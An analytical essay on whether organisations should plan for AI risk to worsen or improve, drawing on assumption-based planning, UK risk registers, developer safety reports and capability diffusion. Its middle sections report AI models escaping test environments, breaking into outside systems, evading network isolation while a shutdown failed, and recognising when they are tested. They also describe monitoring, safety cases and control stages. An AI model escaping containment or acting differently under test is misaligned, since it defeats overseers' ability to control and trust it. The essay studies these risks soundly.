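# Should organisations plan for AI risk to get worse or to improve gradually?

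## What it means to plan on an assumption about AI risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud and breaking into computer systems, both of which criminals use AI to do. Malfunctions range from everyday mistakes in work that people have handed over to AI, to loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways that nobody can direct or stop. Systemic risks come from heavy use of the technology, which may put people out of work or weaken their independence of judgement.

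Hospitals, banks, software firms and governments all prepare for some of these harms, and how they prepare depends on whether they expect the danger to grow or shrink. They are concerned with net risk, the expected harm that remains after safeguards and defences. An organisation can assume deterioration and plan as though net risk will rise over the period of the plan. It can assume gradual improvement and plan as though safeguards and experience will gradually lower net risk. Or it can try to make a plan that works whether net risk rises or falls.

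A planning assumption, such as that AI risk will get worse or that it will improve gradually, is a statement about the future that planners treat as true so that people can act. A forecast, by contrast, is an estimate of what is likely to happen, ideally with a probability.

Suppose a hospital must set its computer security budget today for the next three years, and its head of security thinks there is a 50% chance that attacks will do about as much harm in three years as they do now, a 30% chance that they will do more, and a 20% chance that they will do less. That forecast is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the budget. The hospital must still decide whether to sign a contract for round-the-clock monitoring and whether to pay for a second copy of its patient records, out of attackers' reach. The head of security may consistently plan as though attacks will get worse while believing that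 they probably won't, because a hospital that loses its records has to turn patients away. A bank with the same forecast might just as consistently plan on no change, if it can hire extra staff within weeks of seeing trouble.

People also check forecasts and assumptions differently. If a forecaster often gives 30% chances, those events should happen about three times in ten. To check an assumption, people ask whether the plan would still work if the assumption turned out to be false. US military doctrine, quoted in Marshall's *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (2011), distinguishes a fact, such as the verified position of enemy forces, from an assumption, which is a supposition. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption more broadly, as any assertion about the future that underlies what an organisation does or plans to do, however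 sure of it people feel. This definition deliberately does not depend on whether the assertion is true, because the judgements most likely to hurt an organisation are often the ones its staff have come to regard as facts.

### Assumption-Based Planning

James Dewar and his co-authors at RAND, a non-profit research institute, developed their method while helping the US Army with an exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. Security planners had mostly planned for a single most likely future, which they extrapolated from current trends. The RAND team thought this was reasonable in a stable world, and they considered the Cold War stable. After the Soviet empire collapsed, no single future was very likely, so a plan fitted to the most likely one could be badly wrong.

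Their alternative begins with an existing plan. Planners first list the assumptions it depends on, then keep those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. Dewar calls these "load-bearing" in his later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*. Many are unwritten. One way to find them is to ask what would have to be true for each choice in the plan to be right. When the RAND team went through a draft of Army doctrine in this way, it found 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit. Our hospital's budget might pay for installing software fixes once a month. That choice makes sense only if the hospital can usually install a fix before attackers exploit the flaw, and quite possibly nobody there has ever stated this assumption.

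Planners next ask which of these assumptions could fail before the planning horizon, the farthest date the plan covers. They look for plausible events, even unlikely ones. Dewar and colleagues warn that technical people in particular tend to underestimate how quickly change *can* come, as opposed to how quickly it will. For the hospital, the relevant event is an AI tool turning a newly published flaw into a working attack within hours, which is hard to call implausible over a three-year plan.

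For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners then work out three kinds of response:

- Signposts are observable events, chosen in advance, that show an assumption to be failing. The hospital might pick two break-ins at similar hospitals within a week of a fix coming out. A signpost has to be unambiguous, and the RAND team adds that it should not be something an opponent can fake.
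- Shaping actions help the assumption to hold. The hospital could cut the time it takes to install urgent fixes from a month to two days.
- Hedging actions prepare for the case where the assumption fails anyway, such as rehearsing a week of work on paper records.

Dewar explains the difference between shaping and hedging with the example of someone who has a dinner date on Friday and an unreliable car. Taking the car to the garage beforehand is shaping. Asking a neighbour on Thursday whether you could borrow theirs is hedging, which takes more imagination because you have to picture the breakdown first.

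Dewar concedes that the surprises the method has prevented are hard to count, and offers cases instead. In late 2000, he and his colleagues pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to think about a downturn, and the market fell before the firm had properly done so. Dewar says the firm was not fully prepared, but not fully surprised either. This account comes from the method's inventor, and even he claims only a modest benefit. The method also tests a plan that somebody has already made, so it can't be used to decide whether the hospital should assume deterioration or improvement. It does require discipline whichever assumption the hospital chooses. If the hospital assumes deterioration, for example, it should be able to name today what it would take as a sign that the risk is falling.

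### The reasonable worst case

British emergency planners also use a "reasonable worst case". The House of Lords select committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes this as a subjective judgement that falls somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst conceivable one, and stresses that it is a planning tool, not a prediction. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) similarly defines it as the worst plausible version of a risk, once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, officials assume that half the population falls ill, but note that the real figure could be higher or lower. For river flooding, they assume a two-week event in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. The hospital in our example would find the same kind of scenario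 in the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which covers acute threats to health over five years.

A reasonable worst case describes how bad an event would be if it happened. It doesn't imply anything about whether such events are becoming more or less common, so a hospital could plan for a two-week loss of its computers while expecting the danger to shrink every year. "Chronic" risks, which build up over time instead of striking on a particular day, are different. For these, an older set of instructions to British officials, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, calls for a worst case in the form of an increase or decrease over a stated period, so planners have to commit to a direction.

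Officials then identify consequences that many of the worst cases share, such as lost power or absent staff, and set a maximum plausible scale and duration for each. These National Resilience Planning Assumptions support general plans that should work in many different emergencies. Such plans give some protection if officials prepare for the wrong scenario, as Britain did when it prepared for influenza and then faced Covid-19.

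### What a national register ranks and what it leaves out

The worst cases go into the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), an internal government document. Its public version is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which appeared in July and contains 87 single risks and eight linked scenarios. Each risk gets two scores from one to five. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, among them human welfare, the economy and essential services. The likelihood score depends on these bands:

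| Likelihood score | Chance of the worst case occurring within the set period |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

The pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores five for impact and four for likelihood, which puts it among the most serious risks in the register. Under the older instructions, a risk's place on the grid also helped determine whether it got its own plan or was covered by general planning.

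Much therefore depends on the likelihood figure, which for deliberate attacks is often little more than an educated guess. The House of Lords committee found that such estimates can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. On the present scale, an error of that size moves a risk by one or two bands.

Before officials rank a risk, they decide whether to include it, and the rules for that decision matter for AI. The instructions that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, which are undated and may no longer apply in full, require a credible possibility that the risk will occur within two years. In general, that means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, *or* credible evidence that potential attackers have both the intent and the capability and that the country is vulnerable to them. Officials also set risks aside as "under review" if they are too small to challenge central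 government, too similar to a more likely risk, too narrowly specified, or too poorly evidenced to assess.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that a two-year horizon and a minimum likelihood exclude the novel, uncertain dangers that advanced AI brings. They prefer capability-based planning, in which a government works out what it must be able to do across many scenarios. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had criticised the two-year horizon in 2021, telling the Lords committee: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, defended the short period, arguing that uncertainty about a risk's direction grows with time.

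The UK government says it now assesses non-malicious risks over five years but keeps the two-year period for malicious ones, such as cyber attacks, because they can change much faster. That is a sensible reason to reassess them often, but it means a hospital with a three-year security budget is planning further ahead than the national assessment of cyber attacks.

The likelihood floor is probably less of an obstacle than it looks. A deliberate attack using AI could qualify by the second route, through evidence of intent and capability, without a likelihood estimate. Loss of control has no attacker in the ordinary sense, so it would need an estimate, but Mengesha and colleagues cite forecasts that put severe AI risks well above 1 in 100,000. For a danger with no precedent, the requirements for evidence and for an event within the period seem harder to meet than the floor.

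British officials class AI as a chronic risk, and the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks over the medium to long term. Departments must also show how chronic risks aggravate sudden emergencies. According to the guide to the 2026 register, AI can speed up cyber attacks and make them easier to launch. Officials therefore treat AI mainly as something that makes familiar dangers worse. Mengesha and colleagues say the system does not treat a sudden AI crisis as an emergency in its own right.

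### Four parts of net risk and four paths

"AI risk is getting worse" can mean at least four things: that AI systems can do more, that more people have access to them, that the world is more exposed to harm, or that safeguards are weaker relative to their task. Risk can rise in some of these ways while falling in others.

In the year before Bengio and colleagues published their review in February 2026, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from ones that take a human programmer under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour. Access also widened. At least 700 million people were using leading systems every week by then, though probably fewer than one person in ten was in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Exposure can grow even if AI does not change. The global computer outage of July 2024 showed how many services now depend on the same fragile systems,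 and British officials afterwards added a risk of "digital resilience failure" to the 2026 register. The evidence on safeguards was mixed. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but testing before release became less reliable because models more often recognised that they were being tested.

No single factor determines net risk, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose attackers make 100 serious attempts on a region's hospitals in a year and defences stop 90 of them, so ten succeed. Better tools then reach more attackers and the attempts double to 200, but defences improve and stop 95% of them, so ten still succeed. Someone who tracked only capability and access would conclude that the risk had doubled, when it hadn't changed. If the hospitals then connected their telephones and drug cabinets to the same network as their records, ten break-ins would do more harm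 than before, even though the attackers had done nothing differently.

Net risk might follow any of four broad paths over the life of a plan. It could rise steadily, so that a budget that suits the first year falls further short each year after. It could fall steadily. It could rise and then fall, if attackers adopt new tools before defenders do and the defenders later catch up. A budget set by the three-year average would then leave the hospital short in the worst months and with more than enough afterwards. Or risk could move in sudden steps, staying flat until some new ability spreads and then jumping, in which case a quiet year is weak evidence about the next one.

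An organisation can't tell from published scenarios of AI progress which path it is on. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows, continues at its recent rate or accelerates dramatically. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) calls the course of the AI transformation highly uncertain. The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) summarises its five scenarios, which run from slower progress and less disruption than people expected to a take-off that brings strong growth, widespread job losses and severe risks. These scenarios mostly describe the technology and its effects on the economy. But the net risk to a particular hospital could rise while AI progress stalls, because last year's abilities reach more criminals. It could also fall during rapid progress if the hospital's defenders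 gain more from the new tools than its attackers do.

The word "gradual" describes a speed, but people often hear it as reassurance. British officials define chronic risks as those that *gradually* erode the economy, security or way of life over many years, and AI is one of their examples. The House of Lords committee counted slow-building dangers, such as growing antibiotic resistance and the collapse of ice sheets, among extreme risks. Even a risk that is gradually falling can be costly. If a harm costs a hospital group £100,000 this year, £50,000 next year and £25,000 the year after, it costs £175,000 in total. A harm that starts at £10,000 and doubles every year costs £70,000 over the same three years. The group therefore needs to know the current level of the risk as well as its direction.

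### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues explain why organisations can't safely wait for better data, a problem they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to interpret. Acting too early may waste effort and entrench measures that turn out not to work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

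Bengio and colleagues had policymakers in mind, and more research will not necessarily remove policymakers' uncertainty. For instance, cases of AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. If models behave differently when they detect a test, a pre-release test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

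The hospital's board has to approve three years of spending on a fixed date, using figures that stop at the present. If it waits until the trend is clear, last year's budget stays in force, and until the board decides, the hospital is planning as if AI risk will not change.

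## The case for assuming that AI risk will get worse

Some of the organisations with the earliest view of what AI can do plan as though the danger will grow. They include the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and the cyber security agencies of five governments. They argue mainly that AI systems improve faster than people can build protections, so today's margin of safety will shrink unless somebody works to maintain it.

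### Who plans this way

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) is the clearest example. In it, the company said it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels of cybersecurity capability". "High" is a grade in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling models as they become more dangerous. A model is graded "High" if it can write working attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or substantially help with stealthy break-ins at companies and industrial plants.

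OpenAI wasn't forecasting that its next model would reach that level. But its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. When scores rise that fast, a company that waits for each model's results before starting on safeguards may have only weeks to build them.

The assumption looked mild eight months later, when OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out the next grade, "Critical", for a forthcoming model called Astra. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. *Path to Astra* reports that, after further tests, OpenAI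 made Astra the first model to receive that grade.

Government agencies have given similar advice to organisations that are affected by AI but don't build it. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised defenders to assume that attackers have capable AI. On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". They wrote that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. The advice was stronger by December, when the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told all organisations that the "unrelenting progress" of the most advanced models had changed their risk calculus.

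The Five Eyes statement sounds gloomier than its content. The agency heads expect AI to improve cyber defence over time, which fits a risk that rises and later falls better than one that rises for good. An assumption that expires in months could also turn out wrong in either direction. Their practical advice is modest, and they say none of it is new. They advise organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install fixes faster, deal with software that its maker no longer supports, limit who can log in to each system, and rehearse for a break-in. For our hospital, assuming that the risk will get worse would mostly mean doing this year what it had tentatively planned for the next two.

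Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the broadest version of the case in three essays published in 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January, sets out to map the risks and begin a plan against them. He thinks it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which quotes the essay.

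In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing much faster than lawmakers were responding. Four years earlier, he wrote, AI models could hardly produce a coherent line of code, and now they wrote most of the leading developers' software, while the US Congress can take several years to act. He welcomed policymakers' new openness to action but worried that their first steps were already at least a year behind. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow down so that safeguards could catch up.

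### What OpenAI did

OpenAI's December assumption was mostly about other people misusing its models. To prepare for that, it trained models to refuse harmful requests, watched for abuse, hired outside experts to try to get past its defences, and planned to give vetted defenders better access than the public.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, a few staff were trying out a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model. In the same month, other OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had foreseen this ability but was less prepared for its own models to use it without being asked.

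The first large pause followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. The company admitted that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools, and it extended monitoring to all such training and testing for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had graded High. It estimated that the monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use.

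OpenAI also set a rule for its most serious alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, as under the December assumption, people who don't know whether something is dangerous act as if it is.

OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it described were still theoretical, as Axios pointed out in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

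The new arrangements performed poorly on 20 September. A model in training that should have had no internet connection found a gap in the network address filtering and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), so the model ran until a staff member stopped it manually two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

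During this second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally this would be a "safety case", an explicit argument, backed by evidence, about how much risk a system carries. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Under such a rule, a run stops by default unless its team can justify continuing. OpenAI calls rigorous safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that engineers can't foresee.

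By November the company had a fuller system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* appeared on the 18th, and a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes it in detail. A model now passes through three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next:

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, inside isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
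| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models offline and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the offline environment. The company says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence for safety doesn't meet its standard. A central control can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

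That is an improvement on September, and people who expect gradual improvement can fairly cite it. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, so they exclude the time staff take to decide. OpenAI also made most of these changes after something had gone wrong. Its assumption seems to have made it readier to stop, but didn't help it much to foresee where the failures would come from.

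### The argument in steps

These bodies put the case in different ways, but it comes down to this:

1. AI abilities that could do harm grow quickly.
2. Safeguards take longer to build, and so do the institutions that require them.
3. Tests miss some dangerous abilities and behaviours, so people learn late that a safeguard is no longer good enough.
4. The margin between what AI can do and what safeguards can handle will therefore shrink, unless someone acts before the need is obvious.

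Our hospital installs software fixes once a month. Suppose attackers now take 60 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, which leaves the hospital 30 days to spare. If AI halves the attackers' time every year and the hospital gets five days faster every year, then after one year the attackers need 30 days and the hospital needs 25. After two years the attackers need 15 days and the hospital needs 20, so attacks arrive before the fixes even though the hospital has improved every year.

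The example also shows where the argument could fail. If the hospital halved its time every year too, it would always install its fixes before the attackers were ready. Fast-growing abilities therefore raise the risk only if safeguards improve more slowly.

How far safeguards lag behind AI capability varies a great deal. OpenAI rebuilt much of its research security within weeks, although it reported "great cost and delays", and many research tasks were still on hold when it wrote. It also expects AI models to do most security work soon. If that works, protection could grow along with capability, and safeguards could stop lagging behind at the leading developers. Legislatures are much slower, as Amodei argues, and so is a hospital that sets its budget every three years. I therefore expect the argument to hold better for organisations far from the laboratories than for the laboratories themselves.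 This is a problem because those organisations have less information and less skilled defenders.

The claim about tests has good support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists several ways the company's assessment could be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, they might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get bigger. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, highlights Anthropic's disclosure that a gap in its automatic filters, relevant to chemical and biological weapons, had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it.

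Groups of AI agents can also behave in ways that tests of each agent alone don't predict, and the size of the group can change the outcome. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, raised this in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. The problem matters in practice because OpenAI has used as many as 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem.

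A high test score can exaggerate the danger, because a model that solves practice puzzles may do much worse against a real company with alert staff. But failing to find an ability is usually weak evidence that a model lacks it, especially if testers have only days with the model and criminals could then have months. So I think missed dangers deserve more weight than exaggerated ones, although nobody has measured which are more common.

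People who hold this view also argue for acting quickly. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. Time spent fixing old software is worth more while mainly defenders have the best tools for finding flaws. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, applied the same reasoning to legislation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He conceded that no first step would be perfect but thought waiting too long was now the greater risk.

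### What METR's review implies

In its August report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning ones that act against what people intend, to be low as of July 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of that judgement in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence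 suggested.

It is tempting to conclude that the risk must now be rising, because capabilities are. That needs one more premise, which some invented numbers make visible. Roughly, the chance of a catastrophe of this kind is

chance that a model is capable of it × chance that a capable model attempts it × chance that safeguards fail to stop it.

Suppose these probabilities are 2%, 10% and 50%. Multiplying them gives 0.1%, which is low mostly because of the first number. If better models raise the first number to 50% and nothing else changes, the result is 2.5%. To keep it at 0.1%, alignment and safeguards would together have to become 25 times as effective.

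The review therefore supports the conclusion that the risk will rise unless the other protections improve a lot. METR's low opinion of the evidence for those protections is a reason to doubt that they are ready, but it doesn't show that they will fail to improve. The first number can't exceed 100%, at which point the result in our example would be 5%. After that, greater ability could raise the risk only through the other two numbers, for instance by making models better at evading safeguards. A judgement that risk is low because models are limited is therefore a good reason to expect it to rise while they become capable, but a weaker reason to expect it to rise indefinitely.

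Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its two 2026 reports. But it noted that the evidence could still support "very low", so the change may partly reflect greater uncertainty rather than greater danger.

I find METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) more telling. It concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for it. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, the company had less margin than it thought.

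Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says that nothing was removed and that the conclusions did not change. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too thinly staffed and too dependent on Anthropic's permission to hold the company to account. This is a serious objection to Amodei's September proposal that developers give evaluators such as METR lasting, employee-like access. It weakens the October review less, because friendly reviewers would be more likely to overstate Anthropic's protections than to find them inadequate.

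### Do these bodies benefit from alarm?

Critics point out that a warning about how powerful AI has become also advertises the product. Quartz said Amodei's January essay read partly as a "positioning statement". Fazl Barez, who leads Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed OpenAI's decision in September to withhold a new model, but worried about companies "capturing regulation for their benefit". Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield complained that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less anything changes. Security agencies have no model to sell, but warnings can help them justify their budgets. The Five Eyes statement contains no figures readers can check.

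The usual reply is that companies have lost time and money by acting on the assumption. OpenAI gave up two weeks of training in August and about eleven days in September, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and now spends heavily on monitoring. The companies' public support for slowing down also helped to prompt an antitrust lawsuit. They have commercial reasons to play down the risk as well as to stress it, since a company that wants hospitals to buy its agents gains little from telling them that those agents have broken into other people's computers. Lehane asks for mandatory safety rules that would apply only to the few richest laboratories, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI is simply trying to burden smaller rivals.

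These costs are fairly small for such rich companies. Fortune (2026) places the start of Astra's release in early September, less than a month after OpenAI first said the model might be Critical. Axios observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions but that neither was stopping. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In August Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, but it has also admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

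Competition may explain some of this gap between words and conduct. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. OpenAI wants all the leading developers to agree on limits that none would pass without showing adequate safeguards. It has not specified where the first limit should be.

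A hospital can therefore discount the adjectives companies use and the policies they propose, but it should give more weight to disclosures that embarrass the company making them, such as a failed shutdown or a filter with an eleven-month gap. METR's finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate deserves similar weight, because Anthropic had good reason to want a more favourable one.

### "Assume the worst" is not a probability

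Another objection is that the instruction to assume the worst does not include an estimate of how likely the worst is, so a board could use it to justify any budget.

A planning assumption doesn't need to be the most likely outcome. Most people who assume that AI risk will get worse also plan for something well short of the worst case. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI planned for the "High" grade in its framework, although the framework already had a more dangerous one, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend basic maintenance.

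Amodei has expected severe dangers for years, but says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form they would take, so laws written then could easily have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency rules. He began to support binding tests, modelled on those for aircraft, only in 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the most advanced models posed a serious danger to computer security. He thinks that stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, but writes, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." This seems to me the strongest form of the position, because an organisation that adopts it assumes that the danger will grow but waits for evidence of what form it will take before committing to the most expensive measures.

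The objection still has some force against the standard that OpenAI applied to Astra in August, which was that it could not rule out the Critical grade. Whether a company can rule something out depends on its tests as well as its model. Models now score so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research that developers can no longer use those tests to distinguish a worrying model from a harmless one. A developer with such tests can't rule out danger even if there is none. As tests age, developers will be unable to rule out danger more often, and a company that follows the standard strictly will take more and more precautions for reasons that have little to do with risk. OpenAI's later tests did support its caution about Astra, but that is a single case.

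Better tests would help, and so would stating in advance when precautions can be relaxed. When OpenAI paused work in September, it said it would resume once it had validated its fixes and completed further adversarial testing. The Five Eyes agencies have told organisations to prepare for worse but have not said what evidence would show that the worst had passed. A hospital that follows their advice will have to choose its own criteria for relaxing precautions, and will need a separate comparison of costs to decide how much to spend.

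### From the developers to everyone else

OpenAI and Anthropic can see a new ability before almost anyone else, and they can refuse to release it. Our hospital can't pause an attacker's model, and it will probably learn what that model can do from an attack on somebody else. Early preparation is therefore more valuable to the hospital, particularly for work that takes years, such as replacing old equipment. But the hospital also has less reason to react to every laboratory announcement, because an ability that only OpenAI's researchers can use does not yet threaten our patients' records.

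Lehane predicts that such abilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories". If so, the hospital should base its plans less on what the best model can do today than on how soon criminals will have one nearly as good.

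## Why the rapid spread of capabilities could make surprises likelier

Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI ability from the few who first have it to many other developers and users. It can bring an ability that only one laboratory has today to the hospital's attackers. It also changes who might use the ability, what they might try with it and how long defenders have to prepare.

### How abilities spread

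Abilities spread in five main ways:

- Training gets cheaper, so more developers can afford to build a model of a given quality. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of software that recognises what is in a photograph. Training it to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, or weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify these open-weight models.
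- Developers copy a stronger model by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation.
- Thieves steal a model's weights, or insiders leak them. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta had offered it to researchers on request, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024).
- Account holders resell access to a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, to people whom the developer would have turned away.

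Some of these are easier to undo than others. A developer that discovers a reseller can close the account. But the UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that an open-weight release is permanent. People can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private computers that nobody monitors.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may transfer some skills better than others. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is much worse than the best US models at turning software flaws into working attacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason.

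Criminals who download a model pay to run it but not to train it. When AISI had models attack a simulated company network, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

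### Cheaper training also helps the leaders

Pilz and colleagues argue that cheaper training often won't let other developers catch up with the leaders. In their model, a developer's spending on computing power determines how well its AI performs, and better chips and training methods raise the performance that a given sum can buy. This has an access effect, in which more developers can afford any given level of performance. It also has a performance effect, in which the biggest spenders get more for their money too, so they are usually the first to reach new abilities.

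Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly training methods improve. They used scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on the amount of computation *F* used to train it:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability extra computation adds, and *b* is how good the training methods are. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an estimate of 0.168 for *k*. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly six.

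If the price of computation stays the same, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million after one year and $2.8 million after two. But the estimate depends heavily on which of Meta's models one uses to work out *k*:

| Basis for *k* | Yearly gain | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4× | $25 million | $6.3 million |
| Llama | 5× | $20 million | $4 million |
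| Average of three families | 6× | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| Llama 3.1 | 20× | $5 million | $250,000 |

After allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. Their figures cover only the final training run, not staff or failed experiments. They also measured progress among leading models, whose developers increasingly keep their methods secret, so a newcomer may get less than the sixfold gain. But chips also get cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021.

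The performance effect is just as large in this example, because a leader that spends another $100 million after a year can train a model that would have cost $600 million with the old methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 units of capability a year, a little over half of the 0.55 units the best models have been gaining.

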